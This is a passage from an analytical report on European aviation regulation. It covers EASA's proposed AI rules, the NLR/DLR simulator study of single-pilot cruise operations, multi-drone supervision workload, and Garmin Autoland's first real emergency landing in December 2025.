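However, EASA's draft depends on monitoring in service, and a manufacturer can't detect a model's decline without data from real flights. ECA wants data kept strictly within the scope of the originally certified system, which would also stop a developer from using the errors of one version to train the next. A workable compromise would be to record what the system received, what it proposed and what the crew did, and to remove anything that identifies the crew before the manufacturer sees the data. Gaze and pulse data could stay on the aircraft unless investigators needed them after an accident.

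### The industry's comments and the state of the rulemaking

Some of the companies affected by the rules helped write the draft. The group that worked on it included Boeing, Thales, Amazon, the training company CAE and the FAA, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. The FAA took part, but its own roadmap rejects the idea of AI as a teammate.

CAE's regulatory team described the draft favourably in Halldale's first article, emphasising that EASA defines safety expectations, not the technology itself. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, advised training organisations to concentrate on Level 1 systems for now, build up competence and wait for the rules on higher levels. He also reminded them that the AI Act required staff to have sufficient AI literacy. Lawmakers have since softened that duty, so organisations must now take measures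 to support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

Developers seem to be taking the same cautious approach. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes FOR-DEC AI, one of ten finalists that EASA chose from 50 entries for a competition at its AI conference in September 2026. The system helps a crew organise information, compare options and see what is uncertain, and its Spanish developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says that the pilot remains the decision-maker. ECA is unlikely to object to that principle, and its disagreement with EASA concerns products that manufacturers may propose later.

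EASA originally gave the public three months to comment on the NPA, but its comment tool shows that the period ran a month longer, until 10 March 2026. AVweb reported that the agency had still not published its responses in September 2026. EASA has therefore not yet said officially which objections it accepted, including those on Level 2B authority.

The NPA is also only the first half of the work. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742, divides the task into four parts:

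1. a general framework in response to the AI Act;
2. acceptable means of compliance and guidance for it;
3. changes to the rules for the aviation domains named in Article 108;
4. changes for other domains, such as aerodromes.

The NPA covers the first two parts. A second proposal is meant to connect the general framework to the rules for individual domains, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned it for 2026. The terms of reference list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks for amendment, from initial airworthiness to ground handling, but provide for only a "light" impact assessment. That may have been enough for a general text, but it seems insufficient for rules that could change how airlines train every crew.

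The second proposal will determine much of the human role in practice. Rules on air operations would have to specify whether an airliner may depart when its AI assistant has failed. Licensing rules could require pilots to experience wrong AI advice in the simulator, as Kirwan recommends. Controllers probably have the most to gain, because EASA could finally require manufacturers to consider human factors when designing air traffic control equipment.

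### What aviation professionals told EASA

In a survey conducted in 2024 and 2025, EASA also asked aviation professionals to rate their comfort, trust and acceptance for eight hypothetical uses of AI. EASA (2025) reported an average acceptance of 4.4 out of 7 and described this as cautious optimism. If the scale starts at 1, its midpoint is 4, so the average rating was only slightly favourable.

According to CAPA, 66.7 per cent of respondents rejected at least one of the eight uses. This makes them sound more hostile than they were, because each person had eight opportunities to object. If everyone had rejected each use with a probability of 13 per cent, independently of the others, about two-thirds would still have rejected at least one. The figure could also come from respondents who rejected only two or three uses each. The ratings for each use are therefore more useful, since someone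 may welcome AI in maintenance and reject it at the controls.

EASA announced these results without giving the number of respondents or a breakdown by profession, so the averages can't show whether pilots were more sceptical than managers. People with strong views on AI may also have been more likely to answer, which could skew the results either way.

The respondents' main concerns were the limits of AI performance, data protection, accountability and safety. A strong majority wanted robust regulation and supervision by EASA and national authorities. Respondents also feared that people would lose knowledge and skills if AI took over their tasks, as Bainbridge had predicted for process operators in 1983. EASA's concept paper addresses this risk in objective ET-08, under which applicants assess possible de-skilling and counter it through training. This can only work if the airline pays for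 enough training, and lower training costs are one of the attractions of automation.

EASA planned a second survey for 2026, this time of the general public, and wants to compare the answers with those of the professionals. Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* lists the survey's five scenarios: automatic drone landings, pre-flight traffic planning, predictive maintenance, automatic taxiing, and airport planning such as gate allocation. The comparison will be fair only for uses that both groups judged, and passengers may rate automatic taxiing without knowing what a runway crossing involves. EASA has said that public approval would not replace certification.

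## The study of one pilot alone in the cruise

The proposed AI rules would not change the number of pilots on an airliner. That would require amending the operating rule that calls for two, a change manufacturers have wanted for some years. Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of a one-pilot cruise on large aircraft, according to Travel Tomorrow. EASA commissioned a study of the idea. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) led it, working with its German counterpart, DLR.

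### What the manufacturers proposed

Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), an airliner carries two pilots, and both work during take-off and landing. In the cruise, one can sleep while the other flies. Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would have only one pilot on board for the whole flight.

The aim of eMCO is to need fewer pilots on long flights, which often carry a third pilot, as Air France flight 447 did. Two pilots could cover some of these flights by taking turns to sleep, if the law let them stay on duty longer in return.

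The study's cost estimate leaves out this saving because Rutten and colleagues assumed that the EU would keep its limits on flight time. They therefore expected airlines to pay for new systems, procedures and training and earn nothing back, so their estimate is of little use for the version that airlines would want to buy, with relaxed limits. Relaxed limits would also put pressure on crews. If a flight could legally reach its destination only because its pilots slept in turn, interrupting a rest might force it to land early. Pilots in the study's simulator trials worried about this.

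Pilots already fly alone for short periods, when a colleague goes to the toilet or takes a "controlled rest", a nap at the pilot's station. EASA's guidance limits the nap to 45 minutes and adds 20 minutes for waking up fully. An eMCO segment would last two to two and a half hours.

Before approving eMCO, EASA would want proof that flights would be as safe overall as they are with two pilots at the controls, a standard called an equivalent level of safety. A manufacturer could make up for the absent pilot with a cockpit that reduces workload, help from the ground, or a system that detects when the flying pilot falls ill. To apply the standard, the NLR team listed the situations a crew has to handle, from radio calls to fires, and asked what would change in each if one pilot were resting. The team drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator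 trials.

### The A350 trial: a sick passenger and a double failure

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger trial, which took place in Munich in September 2024. Nine crews flew two scenarios each in an A350 simulator. In every scenario, the captain rested while the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew. The researchers assigned the roles this way to see how the second-in-command would decide when to call the captain back.

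A segment could last up to 150 minutes, including the time to wake up, recover and brief, but both scenarios cut it short. Nobody slept. The captains waited in a briefing room or at the coffee bar, knowing they would be called, and were back in their seats about three minutes after the call. For 15 minutes after the call, they could look at the displays and listen to a briefing, but the procedure did not allow them to operate anything or join in decisions. The 15 minutes represented sleep inertia, the grogginess that impairs thinking after waking.

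In the first scenario, the aircraft was off Portugal, flying from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, when the cabin crew reported a dizzy passenger. Ten minutes later the passenger was unconscious, and after another ten he had recovered. Shortly afterwards, a doctor on board called for an immediate landing. Meanwhile, the weather in Lisbon, the most obvious diversion airport, grew worse until the airport closed.

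In the second, an aircraft flying from Munich to San Francisco had just started across the North Atlantic when one of its two hydraulic systems overheated. The flying pilot had to shut down that system's pumps. As the captain sat down again, the other system began to lose fluid. The flight controls then depended on an electrical backup, and the aircraft needed a much longer runway.

#### When to wake the captain

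The hydraulic fault came with an amber caution, which the crews' checklist listed as a reason to end the captain's rest. All nine flying pilots called the captain back. The sick passenger left more room for judgement. Four pilots called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin because they expected to become busy, while the other five waited for the doctor's request. Under the 15-minute rule, these five would have had to plan and begin a diversion alone.

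First officers said after the trial that they would hesitate to wake a captain without good reason. On a real flight the pressure to let the captain sleep would be stronger, so the trial probably made calling the captain early look easier than it is. The pilots asked for criteria as clear as the amber caution, but such criteria are hard to write for a passenger who gets worse, then better, then worse again.

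#### Workload and awareness

The pilots rated their own workload from 0 to 10 and answered ten questions that gave an awareness score between 4 and 70. The table gives median ratings.

| | Sick passenger | Double hydraulic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flying pilot's mental workload until the captain resumed duty | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Flying pilot's mental workload afterwards | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Flying pilot's awareness until the captain resumed duty | 39.0 | 32.8 |
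| Captain's awareness during the recovery period | 49.6 | 46.9 |
| Captains who took an active part before the 15 minutes were over | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Individual ratings varied widely around the medians. During the hydraulic failure, two flying pilots rated their mental workload at 10 and two at 0. The ratings understate the load on a pilot who is truly alone, because most captains broke the rule and helped, often by calculating the landing distance. They found it unnatural to sit and watch during an emergency for which they were responsible.

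The awareness scores suggest that the captains caught up quickly, and most said the A350's status pages made this easy. But the captains rated their own awareness, and pilots can't take into account events they never heard about. The captains had also been awake the whole time.

Several pilots thought the hydraulic failure would have been much harder on an older Airbus, because the A350's autopilot kept working. Even so, one flying pilot accidentally disconnected it seconds after the first fault. He noticed only because this set off another warning, and he blamed the mistake on his workload.

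#### Choosing an airport

In 8 of the 18 flights, the flying pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain to return and recover. In four of these, the crew later changed airports. One pilot had headed for Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. He discovered the mistake while explaining his decision to the captain, and the crew went to Faro instead. The detour would have added only a few minutes, but the error could have been far more serious if the crew had discovered it during the approach.

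Flying alone was not the only cause of such errors. In another crew, a captain who had returned early also picked Lisbon at first and missed the same notice. Two pilots don't necessarily make fewer mistakes, but they are more likely to find them, especially when one has to explain a choice to the other.

The rule that kept a groggy captain from making the decision also influenced it, because the aircraft flew on while the first officer waited. One first officer continued towards Iceland until his captain could take part, and the airports behind them in Britain became less and less attractive. An airliner covers about 120 nautical miles in 15 minutes.

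Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculation, although it still worked. The result ruled out every nearby runway and left London, about an hour further away, as the option, despite a warning to land as soon as possible. The study could not establish whether the crews had forgotten reverse thrust or wanted the extra margin. They made their final choice with both pilots in the cockpit, so the omission may have had nothing to do with eMCO.

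That uncertainty comes from the trial's design. No crew flew either scenario with two pilots on duty from the start, so nobody knows how many would have overlooked the closure at Lisbon anyway. Niedermeier and Buch say the trial could identify hazards but not measure how likely they are. Measuring them would take far more crews. If 5 per cent of normal crews chose an unsuitable airport and eMCO doubled this to 10 per cent, researchers would need about 430 crews in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

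### The A320 trial: sleep, boredom and an engine fire

The second trial did involve sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) report in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* that they wanted ten crews to visit DLR's A320 simulator in Braunschweig twice each, but after ten months of recruiting they had five crews, who came once each. The pilots received only their expenses, the sessions began at three in the morning, and reduced crews were a sensitive subject among pilots.

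The participants had slept about three and a half hours when they arrived, and the simulated flight began at six. This time the captain flew and the first officer slept in the cockpit seat, wearing electrodes that recorded the sleep. Two crews completed a 150-minute segment. For the other three, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. Three minutes later an engine caught fire. The first two crews had the same fire 40 minutes after their segment ended.

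The newly woken first officers had slept for 38 minutes on average and had been awake for about four minutes when the fire started. These figures come from two pilots because the sensors failed in one crew. All three crews were about as fast as the rested crews, pressing the fire button after 1.0 minute, compared with 0.9, and releasing the second extinguisher after 2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8.

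However, one of the three first officers did not consider himself fit to act after waking up, so his captain was in effect still alone. The captain did both pilots' work and checked himself as best he could. He succeeded, but with more effort.

An engine fire is also a mild test of sleep inertia, because crews practise it regularly and follow a checklist. Fischer and colleagues note that grogginess generally affects accuracy more than speed. The first officers had woken from light sleep in the morning. It would be harder to wake from deep sleep in the middle of the night, or to handle a problem with no checklist.

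The captains who stayed awake may be the greater concern. Four of the five reported high fatigue during the segment, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Those who flew the whole segment were bored, and they moved less and made fewer calls than they wanted to, to avoid waking their colleague. One thought the pilot flying might be a bigger problem in an emergency than the one who had just woken up.

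The experiment denied the captains coffee and food, which made it harder for them to stay awake. It also had no comparison crews with both pilots on duty throughout, so Fischer and colleagues could not separate the effect of being alone from that of a short night. The pilots' remarks about not disturbing the sleeper suggest that being alone played a part, since conversation helps keep pilots awake in an ordinary cockpit.

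The resting pilots did not clearly benefit either. In the full segments, the first officers slept an average of 99 minutes. Afterward, one felt less tired than his captain, while the other felt no better. The benefit may take an hour to appear, and the measurements ended before then.

### The final risk assessment

Rutten and colleagues combined these results with the rest of the study in June 2025. They identified three main problems: detecting that the flying pilot is incapacitated, replacing the cross-check, and dealing with sleep inertia. They also discussed handover briefings and toilet breaks.

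#### A pilot who falls ill or falls asleep

In a 1971 experiment, one pilot simulated a subtle incapacitation, and the other took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, with an average of a minute and a half. Rutten and colleagues want a monitoring system that does as well, but found none. Cameras can measure how far a pilot's eyelids close, but sunglasses and changing light may prevent this. Pilots would probably refuse sensors for brain or heart signals. A system that looks for illogical inputs has nothing to analyse during long stretches of cruise, when even a healthy pilot makes no inputs.

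Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, though a cargo flight may have no cabin crew. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, the next check would come seven and a half minutes later on average. With the autopilot on, this delay might do no harm, but it would matter greatly if something else went wrong at the same time. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, for example, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and in that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask.

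Sudden medical collapse is very rare: *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites a rate of 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours. But pilots in the project's survey reported noticing a subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, roughly 40,000 times as often. The survey figure is rough because it includes severe fatigue and because pilots who had seen such a case may have been more willing to respond. Even if it is 100 times too high, subtle cases would still far outnumber sudden ones, and machines are worst at detecting the subtle ones.

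#### Cross-checks and briefings

The flying pilot has nobody to check an entry or question a plan. Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural solution for this. A lone pilot can check some of their own work, but a pilot who misreads a notice once may well misread it again.

Briefings before and after the rest can recover part of what is lost. Before the rest, the two pilots should agree on diversion airports and review their weather, so that the flying pilot has a joint plan if something happens. After it, the flying pilot has to explain what has changed. If an emergency has ended the rest, the flying pilot must do this while still handling the emergency, so the assessment recommends completing the urgent actions first. Pilots in the A320 trial found it hard to work as a crew again after an interruption. EASA's guidance on controlled rest asks for a briefing but does not specify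 its content.

#### Sleep inertia and toilet breaks

Published research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. Most captains in the A350 trial could not keep to a fixed waiting time of 15 minutes, and several pilots asked to judge for themselves when they were ready. According to the assessment, however, people judge their own grogginess badly and tend to overestimate what they can do. It recommends guidelines on which information and decisions a newly woken pilot can safely handle. These would be better than a blanket ban because they would be easier to obey. A captain might, for example, be allowed to confirm a choice of airport but not to fly the approach.

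A pilot flying alone would have to stay strapped in throughout. Healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average, so many would struggle with a segment of 150 minutes. Some medical conditions make the need more frequent and less predictable. Rutten and colleagues say that if the flying pilot can't wait until the other has recovered from sleep, the flight effectively has one incapacitated pilot and one groggy one. The A320 pilots thought this might be a bigger problem than fatigue. Shorter segments would help but leave less time for sleep.

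#### What the study concluded

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety between eMCO and normal operations "can currently not be demonstrated". According to the wording quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), this finding uses current cockpit design as its reference and holds within the limits of the research.

The study has considerable limits. Its two trials involved 14 crews in total. Manufacturers said that their eMCO aircraft would have systems for monitoring the pilot and supporting briefings, but they did not give the researchers the details. The study therefore examined today's cockpit with one pilot missing, not the cockpit that Airbus or Dassault might build. It showed that nobody has yet demonstrated that eMCO is safe enough, not that eMCO is unsafe. This is enough to refuse approval, because the applicant bears the burden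 of proof.

One part of the study's reasoning is open to challenge. The definition of eMCO requires an equivalent *overall* level of safety, whereas the study found particular situations in which equivalence could not be demonstrated. eMCO could be less safe in some situations and still be as safe overall if it were safer in others. For example, if planned sleep left both pilots more alert for the landing, that could outweigh some loss of safety in the cruise. The study did not establish whether eMCO would make pilots better rested, so it could not weigh this benefit against the losses. Manufacturers who want to rely on this benefit will have to measure it.

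### Which of the second pilot's tasks a machine could take over

Airbus set itself seven aims in 2022 for an aircraft suited to eMCO, which Roelen and van Droogenbroeck list:

- cope with a drowsy or incapacitated pilot;
- simplify the cockpit and reduce workload;
- help the pilot with system failures;
- make the aircraft more resilient in abnormal events;
- reduce the risk of error;
- preserve the pilot's role and responsibilities;
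- allow a safe toilet break.

The list closely matches the study's findings, so the manufacturer and the researchers largely agree on the problems, though they differ on how soon these can be solved.

| What the second pilot does | What machines can do or could soon do | What no tested system covers |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over the flying | Hold the flight path, descend after a loss of pressure, follow a collision warning; on some small aircraft, land | Choosing an airport and landing an airliner there with no pilot able to help |
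| Notices drowsiness or illness | Track the eyelids, or require the pilot to respond to a prompt | Subtle cases, such as a pilot who is awake but confused |
| Checks the other's actions | Confirm predictable steps, such as shutting down the correct pump | Checking every task and decision, including judgements in unforeseen situations |
| Gives a second opinion | Rank airports by weather and landing distance | Questioning a plan for a reason that is not in the data |
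| Keeps the other pilot company and relieves them | Very little | Almost all of it |

The second opinion is probably the most promising. Pilots in the A350 trial asked for a system that proposes diversion airports and one that automatically passes failures to the landing calculation. The COMBI prototype already suggests airports to two-pilot crews. An assistant that rejected closed airports would have prevented the Lisbon error, and it would need only an up-to-date list of closures, not machine learning.

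Monitoring the pilot is much harder because the system has to be quick without raising many false alarms. Suppose it assesses the pilot once a minute and is wrong one time in a thousand. In a segment of 150 minutes, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14 per cent, so about one rest in seven would be interrupted needlessly. At the rate from the pilots' survey, a real case of subtle incapacitation would occur in about one segment in 200, which makes about 30 false alarms for every true one. Flying pilots would soon stop trusting the alarm, and resting pilots would sleep badly. Letting the flying pilot cancel a prompt before it wakes the colleague would remove many false alarms, but a confused pilot might cancel it too.

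Pilots in the A320 trial said that long periods alone would give first officers fewer chances to learn from experienced captains. The effect would not show up in any simulator trial, and it might take years to appear in the accident record.

#### Why single-pilot flight needs an aircraft that can fly itself

If the only pilot on board becomes incapacitated, there is no second pilot to wake. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US accident data from the 1980s in which 32 pilots became incapacitated on charter and similar flights. Thirty-two people died, all of them on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airlines, incapacitation happened 51 times, and the other pilot landed safely every time.

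The researchers considered several substitutes for the second pilot. A flight attendant or other employee trained to land the aircraft would have to be on every flight and stay in practice. A pilot on the ground who supported one flight continuously would save nothing. One who watched several flights would face long periods of boredom and sudden demands, and would depend on a secure radio link. The remaining option was automation, and the aircraft would have to complete the flight by itself because the pilot might collapse during take-off or landing.

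The pilot would then mostly monitor, and would make any decisions that nobody had foreseen. Bainbridge described this leftover job in 1983, and the pilot would have to do it without a colleague. Even EASA's imaginary co-pilot, Proxima, depends on a pilot who is fit to override it.

### The dispute over crew size

Airbus argues that new technology would let pilots "better organise their presence in the cockpit", Travel Tomorrow reports. Boiardi, an EASA official, had earlier supported part of this argument. According to AviTrader, Boiardi considered the most advanced airliners suitable for solo flying in the cruise because they exceed the minimum certification standards, and named the A350 and potentially the Boeing 787 and 777X.

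The trials give the manufacturers some support. All nine flying pilots in the A350 trial carried out the hydraulic checklists correctly, and most coped easily with the medical emergency. The best argument for eMCO, though, comes from the survey, in which many pilots reported that they had fallen asleep on duty or had seen a colleague do so. Any new system has to be judged against the present one, which already includes flights on which one pilot falls asleep unplanned. Planned sleep, with a briefing beforehand and a monitor watching the other pilot, might be safer.

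That argument supports better rest for today's crews more than it supports smaller crews. The safety gain comes from the sleep and the equipment, so an airline could use the same monitor and briefing and still carry a third pilot on long flights, though it would give up the saving from removing that pilot.

In Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, Juan-Carlos Lozano of ECA, the European pilots' association, calls the push for eMCO "commercially driven" and says it does not address a safety gap. He wants new cockpit technology to complement a crew of several people, not replace it. Tanja Harter, ECA's president, said the study confirmed pilots' long-standing concerns and urged EASA and ICAO to act on it. In Canada, Tim Perry of the Air Line Pilots Association told regulators that two pilots on the flight deck are safest.

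A commercial motive affects how much proof to demand, though it doesn't make a proposal unsafe. Pilots' unions also have an interest, since they have jobs to protect. A regulator might accept some uncertainty about a device that prevents accidents, but has less reason to accept it for a change whose main benefit is a lower wage bill. ECA overstates the study if it treats the results as proof that two pilots must always be at the controls. Neither side has evidence from a comparison of eMCO crews with ordinary crews in a cockpit designed for eMCO.

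The subject was sensitive enough to affect the research. Ferraiuolo (2025) writes in *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* that EASA asked the team members to stop updating and promoting their website and kept them from presenting at public conferences. Airbus, Dassault and Embraer joined the project's consultation group, along with associations of pilots, airlines and controllers.

In September 2026 the FAA announced that it would end exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certified for two. When flown by one pilot, these jets had accidents at about twice the rate of Citations certified for one, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). Both groups had a lone pilot, so the number of pilots can't explain the difference. A cockpit laid out for two probably contributed, but poor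 training may have too, since the FAA also found incomplete and falsified records. These were small jets with one pilot for the whole flight, so the figures can't be applied directly to an airliner with one pilot in the cruise.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

EASA's formal work on reduced crews is rulemaking task RMT.0739. EASA published the task's terms of reference in late 2023, according to Aviacionline's *EASA Delays Decision on Reduced-Crew Operations to 2030*. In January 2025, before the study was complete, EASA postponed the planned decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

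After the study, EASA paused its work on the concept and made it part of a broader plan for a "smart cockpit". Aviation A2Z's *EASA Halts Single Pilot Ops Research Amid Safety and Tech Gaps* (2025) describes RMT.0739 as re-scoped and delayed, with no formal launch, while Rutten and colleagues write that EASA had initiated the task. Both can be partly right, since EASA had published the terms of reference but had not proposed any rule. The two-pilot requirement is unchanged, and the most recently reported date for a decision is 2030. That date could move again because, according to the *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026*, EASA is reviewing its approach to the plan, which contains its rulemaking schedule.

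EASA has changed the order of work more than the date, and now wants the technology first. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, the agency expects systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognise security threats and provide automatic safety backups before it reconsiders eMCO. If manufacturers install these systems in cockpits with two pilots on duty, airlines can record how often a health monitor raises a false alarm while a colleague is there to correct it. Those records would supply the evidence the study lacked without putting a lone pilot at risk.

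The change also weakens the commercial reason to develop such systems. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expected that without regulatory support, projects such as Airbus's DragonFly, which explores advanced cockpit automation, might stay at the research stage for some years. An airline that has to pay two pilots anyway will buy a monitoring system only if it makes flights safer or cheaper in some other way.

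Work on assistants for two-pilot crews continues. FOR-DEC AI, the decision aid that AVweb described, shares its name with FORDEC, a method several airlines teach for working through facts, options, risks and benefits before deciding. Some crews in the A350 trial used FORDEC after the captain returned, and one of them found the Lisbon error that way.

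## Flights that no pilot supervises continuously

With assistants such as FOR-DEC AI, at least one pilot still follows the flight from start to finish. No one follows the whole flight when a cargo drone flies its route while its operator attends to other drones, or when a small aircraft lands itself after its only pilot has collapsed. If such a system contains machine learning, it falls under EASA's Level 3, advanced automation. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper contains the first guidance for that level.

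### Remote and delegated oversight

When it announced the non-binding draft, EASA described Level 3 operations as those where the end user is "either remotely present, or not present during the operation". These two cases match sublevel 3A, where a person can override the machine after an alert, and sublevel 3B, where nobody can.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two forms of oversight for these flights in EASA's draft. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human monitor. The essay presents both as EASA's answer to Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight. It covers only the draft's opening chapters, so it doesn't describe how independent the operational oversight system has to be. EASA's announcement doesn't use the terms "remote oversight"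 or "delegated oversight".

Suppose an uncrewed cargo aircraft approaches an airfield at night, and a learned model uses a camera to find the runway. An oversight system could compare the model's estimate of the aircraft's position with satellite navigation, check the height and remaining fuel, and trigger a go-around if the two positions differ by more than a set distance. It would need its own sensors, because glare on a shared camera could cause errors in both systems. It would also need its own developers and data, because two models trained on the same images may have the same gaps.

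If the oversight system is itself a learned model, its maker again faces the problem of proving that such a model works. Programmed rules are easier to certify but cover only situations that engineers foresaw. A rule that compares positions won't detect a village market on a drone's landing site, which a person looking at the camera image would see at once.

Under remote oversight, a person checks the flight only after an alert, and the aircraft raises alerts only about problems it detects. If a machine-learning model misidentifies a landing site with high confidence, the aircraft raises no alert. At Level 3A, a manufacturer could therefore have an independent system raise the alerts and a person judge them.

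The essay also describes a shift in safety risk mitigation, the last of EASA's four building blocks, from the uncertainty left by opaque models to automation that runs with little or no direct human oversight. Measures such as programmed limits and conventional backups matter most for such automation because no pilot will notice problems that these measures miss.

The consultation on the draft lasted ten weeks and closed on 12 August 2026. EASA scheduled updates on the concept paper for its AI conference in Cologne on 9 and 10 September. On 5 December the consultation page still had the proposed issue and no final version. It also had a "comment-response document", which is probably the form for submitting comments. EASA's proposed rules go no higher than Level 2, so a manufacturer planning a Level 3 product has only this draft to work from.

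### One operator and several aircraft

EASA's guidance on the drone rules, in the *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), uses the term "multiple simultaneous operations" for one crew flying several aircraft at once. The drone rules apply whether or not the aircraft contain machine learning. Either way, an operator who gets an alert about one of many aircraft has to find out what is happening in time to act.

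The time available depends on the problem. Take a delivery drone that cruises at 25 metres per second:

| Problem | Time for a decision | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| A helicopter approaches head-on at 60 metres per second, and the drone detects it at 2 kilometres | About 24 seconds until they meet | Almost nothing |
| The battery will last 12 more minutes, the nearest alternative landing site is 8 minutes away, and the drone must keep a 2-minute reserve | 2 minutes | Choose where to land |
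| The destination closes 25 minutes before arrival | Many minutes | Plan a new route and tell the customer |

In the helicopter case, the drone has to move out of the way by itself and report afterwards. Asking the operator for a decision would only distract them. The battery case is the hardest to design for, because a person can help, but only if they understand the problem almost immediately.

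On Air France flight 447, the display never showed the pilots what the underlying problem was. A drone's alert should identify the aircraft and state the problem, the options, the deadline and what the drone will do if nobody answers. For example, it could read, "Drone 4 can't reach its destination on this battery. It will divert to the northern landing site at 14:07 unless you choose another." An operator who has been looking at Drone 11 can use that alert without first working out what has happened on Drone 4's flight.

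How many aircraft one person can supervise depends on how often each needs attention and for how long. In a simulator experiment that Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirected them to new targets. Their performance and awareness of the situation were clearly worse with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain compared this result with studies of air traffic control in which controllers did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. They suggested that performance declines once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

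A dozen aircraft is therefore a reasonable first estimate for work that calls for frequent decisions. It is less useful for drones that fly for hours without needing an operator's attention. If each drone raises an alert once every five flight hours on average, and the operator needs three minutes to deal with it, each drone takes up 1 per cent of the operator's time. The 70 per cent threshold would then allow 70 drones.

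| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Chance that another drone raises an alert during those three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 20 | 20 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 70 | 70 per cent | 50 per cent |

With 70 drones, half of all alerts would overlap with another. An operator who has two minutes to choose a landing site and is still busy with the previous drone will often be too late. Average workload is therefore a poor basis for deciding fleet size.

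The table also assumes that alerts are independent, but a thunderstorm or a failed radio mast can affect every drone in an area. If all 20 drones raised an alert at once, the operator would need an hour to deal with them, and the last drone would wait 57 minutes. No realistic staffing level solves this, so each drone needs a safe action it will take without an answer from the operator. An authority could test this by giving operators several simultaneous failures without warning during a quiet shift.

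An operator supervising five drones would have nothing to do for 57 minutes of an average hour. This job is much more like Mackworth's attention experiments than an airline pilot's job is. Adding drones would keep the operator alert but make overlapping alerts more likely.

The radio link is another weak point, because if it fails, nobody can reach the drone and it has to continue alone, whatever level its maker applied for. The evidence for a Level 3A aircraft therefore has to cover flying and landing without human help, at least for as long as a link failure can last. A human override by radio can only be an additional protection.

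### Emergency autoland: a first real use

Autoland, a certified system for small aircraft from the US avionics maker Garmin, takes over the whole flight in an emergency. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. It selects an airport, flies there, radios controllers, lands and brakes to a stop. According to King Air Magazine, it won the 2020 Robert J. Collier Trophy as the first certified autonomous system of its kind. Autoland contains no machine learning, so EASA's AI levels don't apply to it, and it isn't autonomous in EASA's stricter sense.

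On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, according to FLYING's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. At that height, people without oxygen can think clearly for only a few minutes. The two pilots put on oxygen masks, and Garmin's Autoland activated by itself. They were conscious and could have disengaged it, but after some initial confusion they decided to monitor it because the flying conditions were complex. It landed the aircraft safely. This was the first documented activation in a real emergency, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*.

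*Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado* (Particle.news) reports that the aircraft's automatic radio calls announced "pilot incapacitation". The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that neither pilot had been incapacitated. The error did little harm, because controllers who expect an aircraft with nobody at the controls will keep other traffic away from it, but it misinformed them about who was in charge. A button that let the pilots change the message to "pilots conscious and monitoring" would correct this.

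The account of the pilots' reasoning comes from their employer. Thurber (2025) reports in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* that the operator praised their "exceptional judgment" and that Garmin confirmed the landing but deferred further details. Thurber adds that the aircraft flew to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough to fly without cabin pressure, which fits the reported fault.

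On flight 447, an automatic system handed a flyable aircraft to startled pilots, whereas Autoland took control from two pilots who could still have flown. Leaving it engaged was probably sensible, because they were wearing masks and dealing with a pressure failure, and Autoland had already selected a runway and planned the landing. The pilots then had the monitoring job that Bainbridge criticised, but only for the rest of one short flight, during an emergency that gave them good reason to pay attention.

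The EASA level of a learned system with the same task would be hard to judge from this landing alone. Two people supervised the landing and could intervene in everything, as at Level 2A, but if they had lost consciousness, the system would have flown the same approach with nobody able to stop it. EASA gives a system the highest level that fits, so a learned system would be Level 3B, and its manufacturer would have to prove that it could finish the flight alone.

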